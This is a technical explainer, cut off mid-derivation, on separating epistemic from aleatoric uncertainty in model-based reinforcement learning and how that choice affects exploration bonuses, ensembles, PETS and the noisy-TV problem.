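# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in model-based reinforcement learning, and how they shape exploration

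## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and why must an exploring agent tell them apart?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment that predicts what each action will lead to, and it uses these predictions to choose actions. A prediction can be uncertain because the agent has collected too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that explores, trying actions to learn from them, therefore wastes effort if it mistakes randomness for missing data.

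### States, actions and the learned model

At each time step the agent observes a state, which describes its environment at that moment. For a robot arm, the state might be the angle and speed of every joint. The agent then picks an action, such as a torque for each motor, and the environment moves to a new state. This change of state is called a transition. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. For the arm, this number might be higher the closer the hand is to a target. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

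The dynamics are the rule that governs transitions between states. They can be a deterministic function, s′ = f(s, a), or a probability distribution over next states, Pr(s′ | s, a). This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The agent does not know the dynamics at the start. A model-free method learns a policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action leads to, directly from experience, without learning the dynamics. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes model-based methods as first learning the dynamics and then planning with them. Learning the dynamics is an ordinary prediction problem. The agent records every transition it sees and fits a function, now usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. This function is called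 the dynamics model. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats model-based methods as one of the field's main families, alongside value-based and policy-based methods.

A dynamics model does not depend on the reward, so a robot that has learned how its arm moves can reuse the model for a new task. Model-based methods also tend to need less experience than model-free ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used their method, PETS, to train a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, with an eighth of the data that one leading model-free algorithm needed and 1/125 of what another needed. Earlier model-based methods had learned quickly but ended up performing worse than model-free ones, and PETS closed much of that gap by accounting for the model's uncertainty.

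### Planning with the model

Once the agent has a dynamics model, it can predict the outcomes of actions without taking them. It feeds the current state and a candidate action into the model, then feeds the predicted next state back in with the next action, and so on. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout, and the procedure that picks actions by comparing rollouts is called the planner. Some planners use rollouts to train a policy, and others search directly for a good sequence of actions.

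Small errors compound in a rollout because each prediction starts from the one before. Model predictive control limits the effect of these errors. At every time step, the planner looks for the action sequence with the highest predicted total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The agent executes only the first action, observes the state it actually reaches, and plans again from there. The planner uses the later actions to judge the first one, and the agent may never carry them out.

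The simplest way to search for a good action sequence is to draw many at random, score each with the model and keep the best. But a robot with six motors and a horizon of thirty steps has 180 numbers to choose, and a random guess is rarely good. The cross-entropy method improves its guesses over several rounds. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the planner draws a set of sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scores them, refits the Gaussian to the best scorers, called the elites, and draws the next set from the refitted distribution. After several rounds the samples concentrate around good plans, and the agent executes the first action of the final Gaussian's mean. Because the method needs only scores, not derivatives, a computer can evaluate the sequences in parallel. Chua and colleagues found that their agents learned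 faster with it than with random guessing.

In PETS, the agent acts at random for one trial and trains its model on the recorded transitions. It then repeatedly uses the model to plan and act for a trial, adds the new transitions to the record, and retrains. After the first trial, the model learns only about places the planner chose to go, and the planner ranks plans by expected reward alone. If the model wrongly predicts a poor reward somewhere, the planner avoids that place, so the agent collects no data there and the error remains. To correct such errors, the agent needs a reason to go where it has little data, so it must be able to tell where that is. Chua and colleagues noted that epistemic uncertainty would be useful for this and left it to later work.

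### Two slot machines

Two slot machines can illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Each pays either one coin or nothing per play. The agent has played the old machine 10,000 times and won 5,000 times. It has never played the new machine and considers every payout probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses coin flips to show that the same prediction can come from different states of knowledge. A learner that is certain a coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2. A learner with no idea of the coin's bias averages over all possible biases and also gets 1/2.

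Variance, the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean, is 1/4 for the next play on either machine. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how hard an outcome is to predict, and it is one bit for either machine, the most a yes-or-no outcome can have. The machines differ in their posterior, the probability distribution over hypotheses h after updating on the data D, p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h). Here the hypotheses are the possible payout probabilities. The posterior is a narrow spike at one half for the old machine and still flat for the new one.

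The next payout has the same variance and entropy on both machines, but the agent's posterior differs between them. If the new machine pays on its first play, the agent's estimate of its payout probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the old machine pays on its 10,001st play, the estimate rises only from 0.5 to about 0.50005. The uncertainty about the old machine's next payout is almost all aleatoric, while much of the uncertainty about the new machine's is epistemic.

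Suppose the agent explores by giving itself a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the variance of the next payout. (A reward that the agent computes for itself, as opposed to the reward for a task, is an intrinsic reward.) Both machines start with a variance of 1/4, and the agent happens to try the new one first. Its estimate moves to 2/3 if the machine pays and 1/3 if it doesn't, and in either case the variance drops to 2/9. The old machine's variance is still 1/4, so the agent goes back to it and stays, because more plays can't make a fair coin flip more predictable. This happens even if the new machine pays nine times out of ten. If the bonus had measured how much a play was likely to change the estimate, the agent would have played the new machine until its estimate settled, then moved on to whatever else it had little data about.

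Researchers call the general form of this trap the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching a screen of random static. Chua and colleagues warn that a planning algorithm that cannot separate the two uncertainties may choose actions whose reward varies widely, "hoping to learn something", when the variation comes from irreducible randomness with "zero exploration value". In practice, agents estimate epistemic uncertainty with methods such as ensembles, which compare the predictions of several networks.

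For a single bet, a rational agent needs to know only the odds. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter on earthquake risk by a US National Academies expert panel, illustrates this with a coin. Before the flip, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Once the coin has landed but nobody has looked, the same amount of uncertainty is epistemic, and a sensible person would make the same bet in both cases. The distinction matters when new information could improve later decisions.

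An agent with 1,000 plays left expects 500 coins if it stays on the old slot machine. If it spends twenty plays on the new machine and then keeps to whichever looks better, it expects about 617, averaged over all the payout probabilities it considers possible. Spending those twenty plays on the old machine instead would leave the expected total at 500. An exploring agent is always in this position, because it collects data so that it can change its later choices.

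### Where the distinction comes from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to two interpretations of probability from the time between Pascal and Laplace: the stable frequency of an event, and a degree of belief. Risk engineers later adopted the words because they had to quantify dangers that nobody could measure directly.

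The 1996 assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear waste repository, separated two kinds of uncertainty, according to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*. It treated the disruptions that might strike the site over 10,000 years as aleatory, and the inputs to the calculation that the analysts did not know precisely as epistemic. In the same year, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation* (Hora, 1996) examined how to question experts about such quantities, with hazardous waste as the extended example. Hora held that the right label depends on the goals of the risk analysis.

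Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. This is the definition closest to what an exploring agent needs. They also point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mislabels it may miss this dependence. Over 100 plays, the old slot machine will pay roughly 50 coins, give or take 5 or 10. For the new machine, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, because a single unknown payout probability governs all the plays. The same dependence affects a planner that adds up rewards over many steps. If it treated the new machine's uncertainty as independent chance on each play, it would badly understate the range of possible totals.

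By this definition, whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model and the information it receives, so the same physical event can fall under either label. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die. If nobody measures anything about the throw, the result is random and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If someone could measure the starting position and every rotation, the result would follow from physics. The same could be true of the old slot machine if a hidden counter decided when it paid. An agent that saw only the coins would always face a fair coin flip, but if the state included the counter, the agent could learn the rule and predict every payout.

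Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. The National Academies panel saw the same trade-off in earthquake forecasting. Describing a region's earthquakes as a simple random process leaves little epistemic uncertainty. Modeling individual faults, each with an unknown position and state of stress, leaves far more, although the average hazard comes out about the same.

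Some thinkers hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The panel quotes this view, attributed to the statistician Bruno de Finetti among others, and concludes that the classification in earthquake studies is ambiguous unless one accepts that view. The ambiguity is much smaller for a learning agent, because its designer has already fixed what it observes and what kind of model it fits. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that experiments can reduce, so the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which experiments are available. An agent's experiments are its actions, and it learns from them only what its state records.

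If a network is too simple to represent the true dynamics, more data will not remove the resulting errors. Gruber and colleagues count these errors as epistemic, since they define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the true outcome given the inputs and treat all other uncertainty as epistemic. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how machine-learning researchers and physicists use the terms, notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" more narrowly, to mean uncertainty about the trained model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. Chua and colleagues also use this narrow sense, writing that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data. It suits the study of exploration because an agent gathers data by exploring.

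The narrow sense assumes that the network is flexible enough and that the inputs contain the relevant information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think flexibility is a fairly safe assumption for large neural networks. Gruber and colleagues reply that flexibility does not help when relevant inputs are missing or badly measured, as they often are. A walking robot that cannot sense ice will slip at seemingly random moments. After crossing the same yard a thousand times, it can estimate very well how often it slips, but it cannot predict individual slips any better until it has an ice sensor.

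## How does a learned dynamics model separate the two?

The usual way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several neural networks on the same experience. Each network predicts the next state and how much it varies when the same action is repeated in the same state. The average of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and the differences between the predicted states estimate the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. Researchers call such a group of networks a probabilistic ensemble, which gives PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling") its name.

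### What one network learns

A deterministic network outputs a single prediction for each quantity in the state, and training minimizes its squared error. A probabilistic network outputs two numbers per quantity, the mean μ and the variance σ² of a Gaussian. For one quantity s′ in one recorded transition, Chua and colleagues train the network to minimize

(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ².

Up to constants, this is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted Gaussian assigns to the observed value. The left term penalizes an error more when the predicted variance is small, and the logarithm penalizes a large variance regardless of the error. For a squared error of e², the sum is smallest when σ² = e², so over many similar transitions the best variance is the average squared error around the mean.

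Suppose a robot pushes a box that slides 4 cm on half of the tries and 6 cm on the other half. The loss is lowest at a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, where it averages 1. If the network predicted a variance of 4 instead, the loss would be 1.64, and at 0.25 it would be 2.61. So the network learns how much the outcome scatters. Because σ² depends on the state and the action, the network can also learn that the box slides more erratically on one floor than on another. (It does not learn that the box never slides exactly 5 cm, because a single Gaussian has only one peak.)

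The variance is about 1 after either a thousand pushes or a million, so it does not measure how much data the network has seen. The loss also counts errors only at recorded transitions, so training does not constrain the variance in places the agent has never visited. Training ends with one set of weights, although many other sets might fit the data equally well and predict something different elsewhere. Estimating epistemic uncertainty means comparing some of these alternatives.

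### Several networks and the law of total variance

PETS trains five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing N times at random with replacement from the N recorded transitions. Each sample repeats some transitions and omits others, and on average it contains about 63% of the distinct transitions.

In well-explored places, every network trains on much the same data, so their predictions agree. Where there are only a few transitions, one network's training sample may include three of them and another's none. Chua and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 noisy points from two separate stretches of a sine curve. Two bootstrapped networks agreed on both stretches and diverged where there was no data. The spread of the networks' predicted means is called disagreement.

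The ensemble's overall prediction is the average of its members' Gaussians, as if one picked a member at random and then drew an outcome from it. With B members, the variance of that outcome is

(1/B) Σ σ_b² + (1/B) Σ (μ_b − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the average of the members' means. This is the law of total variance: the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means. To derive it, note that the average of s′² under member b is σ_b² + μ_b². Averaging this over the members and subtracting μ̄² leaves the two terms. The mean of the variances is the uncertainty that would remain if one learned which member was right, so it estimates the aleatoric part. The variance of the means is what that knowledge would remove, so it estimates the epistemic part.

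Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, A and B, and a three-member ensemble predicts how far each action will move a box.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Each member's variance | 9 | 0.1 |
| Aleatoric part (mean of the variances) | 9 | 0.1 |
| Epistemic part (variance of the means) | 0.007 | 0.667 |
| Total variance | 9.007 | 0.767 |

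Option A has nearly twelve times the total variance of option B, but the members almost agree about A. If they are right, trying A a thousand times would leave its variance near 9. The members disagree about B, but each predicts an outcome with little noise, so a few tries should show which member is closest and bring the total variance down towards 0.1. An agent that explores wherever total variance is highest would pick A and learn almost nothing, while one that uses the epistemic part would pick B.

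An ensemble of three or five networks gives only a rough estimate of the spread in predicted means. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the compute needed for training usually limits ensembles to between five and ten networks, so the sample will systematically miss some of the less likely models.

### A test with known noise

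Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on artificial problems whose noise they had chosen. They used a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Drawing several sets of weights from this distribution serves the same purpose as training several networks. Their network also took a random number as an extra input, which let it represent outcome distributions with two separate peaks, like that of the box that slides either 4 or 6 cm.

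In one problem, the data lay in three clumps along a curve, and the amount of noise varied along it. The epistemic estimate was high where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not pick out those places. In another problem, a simulated system sent the agent back to the opposite side when it crossed one edge of the space. The epistemic estimate peaked near that edge, although data were scarcest in a different corner, so visit counts would not have identified the region near the edge. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the jump is harder to learn than the ordinary motion and takes more data.

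The model then chose its own training data for 150 rounds and was scored by the log-likelihood of new outcomes, where higher is better. In the system with the jump, it scored 1.18 when choosing by epistemic uncertainty and 0.57 when choosing by total uncertainty. On the curve with uneven noise, the scores were −1.79 and −1.92, respectively. In a third problem, with two-peaked noise, the scores were nearly equal because both kinds of uncertainty rose in the same places.

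The accuracy of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depended on the approximation used. Depeweg and colleagues' preferred method agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that they treat as the gold standard. Two other settings, including the widely used variational Bayes, split the uncertainty differently on the same data.

A policy may also need to respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues trained policies from fixed batches of recorded data, with a separate penalty for each kind. In a simulator modeled on industrial control, penalizing only epistemic uncertainty produced the best policies, steering them away from places where the model was likely to be wrong. In a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies also avoided noise, because turbulence there strongly affects cost.

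### Uncertainty over many steps

A planner needs to know how uncertain the state will be many steps ahead. To estimate this, PETS copies the current state into twenty particles and simulates each one independently. At every step, one member of the ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution over the particle's next state, and PETS samples the next state from it. In TS∞ (TS stands for trajectory sampling), a particle keeps the same ensemble member for the whole rollout, while in TS1 it gets a randomly chosen member at every step.

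With TS∞, one can group the particles by ensemble member and apply the law of total variance. Particles in a group follow the same network, so they differ only through the noise it predicts, and the average variance within groups is the aleatoric part. The variance between the group averages is the epistemic part.

TS1 loses this separation. Suppose three members predict that a cart moves 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 metres per step, with no noise. After ten steps under TS∞, the particles are at 9, 10 and 11 metres, with a variance of 0.667. Under TS1, each step adds an independent variance of 0.00667, for a total of 0.0667 after ten steps, a tenth as much. The members' disagreement looks like a series of small random shocks, but the real cart has one speed, so an error in the predicted speed accumulates from step to step.

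A similar problem affects PILCO, an influential method that models the dynamics with a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). Lines (2019) observes in a Cambridge thesis, *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, that PILCO mixes all the plausible dynamics at each time step, although only one of them can be true. Lines instead drew a function from the model, held it fixed for 100 rollouts, and repeated this for 100 functions. Depeweg and colleagues did the same with sets of network weights.

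The large number of rollouts matters because the average of a few noisy particles is also noisy. With N particles per member, the variance between group averages contains the epistemic part plus 1/N of the aleatoric part. If PETS divides its twenty particles evenly, each member gets four. For option A, the noise would add 9/4 = 2.25 to an epistemic variance of 0.007, and A would wrongly look like a better place to explore than B. Chua and colleagues found twenty particles sufficient, but they used them to estimate average reward, not to separate the uncertainties. Running 10,000 rollouts for every plan would take too long for a planner that scores hundreds of action sequences at each time step.

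Vlastelica and colleagues separate the two with less computation in a method called PETSUS. Their particles still switch between members, but PETSUS also carries forward a single mean prediction with no noise added. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty at each step by averaging the variances that the members predict for the particles. It estimates epistemic uncertainty by having every member predict the next step from the same mean state and measuring how much their predictions differ. Comparing predictions from different particles would not work, because noise has already moved the particles to different states. PETSUS also counts the members' disagreement about how large the noise is, which the variance of their means leaves out.

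Unlike the TS∞ estimate, the PETSUS estimate measures how little the model has learned about the places along a plan, not how uncertain the final position is. In the cart example, it would stay at 0.00667 at every step instead of growing to 0.667, because the members always start from a shared state. The PETSUS estimate suits exploration, and the planner that Vlastelica and colleagues built on it rewards plans that pass through places the model has learned little about. Starting the members from a shared mean state can mislead the planner when outcomes have two peaks. If a ball rolls to the left or right of a post with equal probability, its mean position is inside the post, where the agent has no data and the members may disagree even though the ball can never be there.

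### What the ensemble added in PETS

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and running with the half-cheetah. The probabilistic ensemble performed best on every task except the pole swing-up. Overall, a single probabilistic network came second, an ensemble of deterministic networks third, and a single deterministic network last. How particles moved through the rollout mattered much less than the choice of model.

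Modeling both uncertainties also made the agent more robust. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions, probabilistic ensembles earned higher and more consistent rewards than models that didn't predict noise. Planning too far ahead also hurt performance less. Particles drift apart over a long rollout, so the distant future becomes equally uncertain for all plans and has less influence on the choice between them. A deterministic model predicts a single trajectory with no estimate of its uncertainty, however long the rollout, and its errors compound.

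These results show that uncertainty estimates help an agent choose actions, but they do not show that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are accurate, because the planner averaged over all the particles and never used the two separately.

### Alternatives to training several networks

In the standard Gaussian process, the predicted variance is the sum of a noise term, which is aleatoric, and an epistemic term that shrinks as data accumulate. The variance also remains reasonable far from the data. In the PETS experiments, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed the ensemble on the pole task. But a Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data, and the usual versions assume smooth dynamics, which is a poor assumption for a robot whose feet hit the ground. Chua and colleagues could not run their strongest Gaussian-process baseline on the larger tasks.

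Two other methods need only one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons for each prediction and treats the varying predictions as if they came from an ensemble. A Laplace approximation trains the network normally and then fits a Gaussian around the final weights. This Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit to the data, and sampling weights from it gives many plausible networks.

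*Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Plou, Murillo and Martinez-Cantin, 2024) compares these methods as dynamics models for the half-cheetah, training on the first 18,000 steps of experience and testing on the next 2,000. Its calibration score measures how well the uncertainty estimates rank the model's errors, and lower is better.

| Method | Calibration error | Training time | Memory, relative to dropout |
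|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 32 networks | 0.075 | 123 s | 32 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.048 | 40 s | 2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 34 s | 1 |

The Laplace approximation did best, even though Plou and colleagues applied it to only 1,000 of the network's roughly one million weights. The comparison is slightly uneven because they used a different uncertainty formula for the Laplace model than for the other two. Their ensemble was also more than six times the size of the one in PETS, so a typical ensemble would need much less computation. They dropped variational inference, another way to approximate a distribution over weights, after it performed poorly in early experiments.

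### Predictions far from the data

A planner often queries the model about states the agent has never visited, where a network's predicted variance can take any value. Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity. Such errors could mislead exploration as well as planning. If all five members happened to predict a large variance and similar means for an unexplored region, the region would look like option A, a noisy place that the agent has already learned.

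Chua and colleagues kept the predicted variance between the lowest and highest values found on the training data, which significantly improved their model. These bounds rule out extreme variances, but a variance within them can still be wrong.

Another approach is to stop using the model where its ensemble members disagree. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, trained a policy on short rollouts from a probabilistic ensemble. At each step they compared every pair of members' Gaussians and ended the rollout once the average difference passed a threshold. Their agents learned faster and performed better than those of comparable methods on standard simulated-robot tasks. Ending rollouts early protects the policy from bad predictions only if the members disagree in unfamiliar states.

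### Whether the two estimates are really separate

In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on image classifiers. It compared twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including deep ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations, and split each method's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was 0.78 to 0.99 for every method. A correlation of 1 would mean that both parts ranked the images in the same order, so one of them would be redundant.

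Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet, so a model has less data on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two estimators with a correlation of only 0.15. One was an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and the other measured how far an image lay from the training data. They had tuned the second method to detect the same kind of image corruption that they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption more severe. So it seems possible to build separate estimators for the two uncertainties, but splitting a single model's output did not separate them.

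The two estimates overlap partly because estimates of noise also respond to unfamiliar inputs. *Position*, a 2025 paper on language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimators detect unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones, because a classifier spreads its probability more evenly over the possible labels on such images. The paper compares this to an earlier result for regression, which predicts continuous quantities, as a dynamics model does.

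*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports more encouraging results for classifiers that estimate the two uncertainties separately, using ensemble variance for the epistemic part and a learned measure of ambiguity for the aleatoric part. The epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors. The aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement among human labelers, but only on datasets that recorded that disagreement.

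A robot can get the equivalent of several people labeling the same image by repeating an action in nearly the same state and watching how the results vary. It cannot do this in states it has not reached, which are the ones that matter for exploration. Results from image classification are therefore only indirect evidence about dynamics models. The closest direct test is by Depeweg and colleagues, who successfully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but on small problems with at most two dimensions.

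### Disputes over the definition

Wimmer and colleagues question, in principle, the version of the split that uses entropy instead of variance. In that version, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is also the expected information gain about the model from observing the outcome.

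Wimmer and colleagues conclude that an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is unreliable whenever epistemic uncertainty is present. A slot machine that nobody has played, for which every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, illustrates the problem. Its one bit of entropy splits into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and its variance of 1/4 splits into 1/6 aleatoric and 1/12 epistemic. Both measures count most of the uncertainty as irreducible, even though the agent has no data about the machine. The aleatoric part is only an average over every payout probability the agent considers possible. If the machine in fact pays nine times out of ten, the true variance is 0.09, not 1/6.

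They also hold that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, and mutual information does not meet this requirement. A rigged machine that either always pays or never pays, with equal probability, has a mutual information of one bit, more than three times that of the untouched machine, although the agent knows more about the rigged one.

An exploring agent may have good reason to rank the machines this way, because one play reveals everything about the rigged machine and much less about the untouched one. Wimmer and colleagues note that researchers first proposed the entropy split for choosing which data to collect, where mutual information serves a slightly different purpose. Their objection applies more strongly to using mutual information to report how much a model doesn't know.

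*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) instead measures the uncertainty of each possible label separately. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a variance split of this kind to avoid the faults of mutual information. Variance does avoid one of them. It stays the same when the agent's belief shifts from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.45 and 0.85, whereas mutual information changes even though the belief is no wider. But variance still assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the rigged machine (1/4) than to the untouched one (1/12).

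Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the choice between variance and entropy should depend on the decision at hand. If the loss is the squared error of a prediction, the lowest loss an agent can expect, given its beliefs, is the variance. If the agent must state probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the lowest expected loss is the entropy.

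Bickford Smith and colleagues' main complaint is that the two words cover too many quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the data, for the uncertainty a model would have left after infinite data, and for the current average uncertainty of the ensemble members. With finite data these can differ widely. The current average is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would be left, and they show that it can be a poor one. They still think mutual information is useful for choosing data, as an approximate measure of how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation.

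In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information. Suppose an agent collects all its data in one room, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, decides what happens in a second room. The mutual information between the switch and the second room's outcome is one bit, so all the uncertainty about that outcome counts as epistemic. Yet no amount of data from the first room reduces it, although a single visit to the second room removes it.

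The conflict disappears, as Young acknowledges, if "more data" can come from anywhere, and an exploring agent can enter the second room. Young's analysis also shows why it should do so deliberately. When outcomes in that room are somewhat noisy and only a small fraction η of the data comes from there, the agent needs on the order of 1/η observations before its uncertainty falls much. If it enters the room by chance once in 10,000 steps, it needs tens of thousands of steps to learn what it could learn from a few deliberate visits.

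Young's results on ensembles are more worrying for exploration. When the networks fit their training data exactly, the variance between members at a new input x equals α²‖P_N x‖², where α is the scale of the random starting weights and P_N x is the part of the input that the training data leave unconstrained. The disagreement is therefore zero where the data fully determine the prediction and positive elsewhere, as it should be, but its size depends on α, which the programmer chose before training. This may do little harm when an agent only ranks options within one ensemble, since α scales all their variances equally. It matters much more when the agent weighs disagreement against reward.

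Young also studied predictors that learn across many datasets and end up with essentially the same solution each time. Their disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. In Young's experiments, the disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand. PETS trains its networks from scratch on one growing dataset, so it is closer to the case where α sets the scale.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) warns that, however epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are defined, a model can be entirely certain of a wrong prediction. If all five members of an ensemble make the same mistake about a state, their disagreement there is zero, so an agent that explores by disagreement has no incentive to visit it.

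## Which quantity should an exploring agent seek?

An exploring agent needs a score that is high where it can still learn something and low everywhere else. Researchers have proposed four main scores. Prediction error is how wrong the model's last prediction was, and total uncertainty is how spread out its next prediction is. Both stay high wherever outcomes are random, so they can trap the agent there. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of total uncertainty that more data could resolve, and learning progress is how much the model's predictions have recently improved. In theory, the best choice is a measure of epistemic uncertainty called expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the dynamics. Many agents use ensemble disagreement instead, which is a good substitute only if all outcomes are about equally noisy.

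### Prediction error and the noisy TV

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that agents reward themselves for their own prediction errors, which would send them wherever their model was poor. According to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), it became clear the same year that this method is flawed where outcomes are random, because the errors never go away. Schmidhuber responded by rewarding a fall in the error instead, an early form of learning progress.

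Prediction error can still work well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used it as the only reward for agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. Each agent converted the screen into a short list of features, predicted the next list, and received the squared error as its reward. With the better kind of features, the agents scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Atari games contain little randomness, so most errors came from things the agent had not yet learned.

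Burda and colleagues point out that when outcomes are random, even a perfect model leaves an expected curiosity reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions. They had not seen this in the games, so they built a test for it. An agent started in a 3D maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the goal, and earned a reward of 1 for getting there. It never reached the goal without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time with curiosity. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training.

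Neither kind of features they tried solved the television problem. Inverse dynamics features, one of these, come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Such features should leave out anything the agent cannot affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. But here the agent's action changes the channel, so the screen can help the network infer the action, and the features may include it. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) had more success with features trained to recognize which states follow which. Random static does not help with that task, and a noisy TV left their agent's performance unchanged.

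The trap also occurs in an ordinary game, Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for prediction error kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict the explosions or where the banks would reappear. It covered less and less of the maze, but its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. A rising game score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is exploring.

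### Total uncertainty

The agent learns its prediction error only after it has acted. A planner needs a score for imagined states, and the simplest is the variance or entropy of the model's predicted next state. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, the total variance equals the squared error the agent should expect, so this score has the same flaw as prediction error. This bonus kept the agent in the first slot-machine example playing a fair coin flip forever.

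Total uncertainty causes no trouble if the noise is the same everywhere, because it then equals epistemic uncertainty plus a constant, which does not change which option ranks highest. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) demonstrated this in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by fitting an ensemble of probabilistic networks to points along a curve. With constant noise, total entropy and information gain were highest in the same regions. When the middle of the curve was noisier but well covered by data, the entropy peaked there while the information gain stayed low. Uniform noise also helps explain why prediction error did well in Atari, where the noise is close to zero almost everywhere.

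### Deriving expected information gain

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, and let p(θ) be the agent's current belief about them. If the agent takes an action and observes the next state s′, Bayes' rule turns p(θ) into a new belief, p(θ | s′). The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old belief to the new one, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved:

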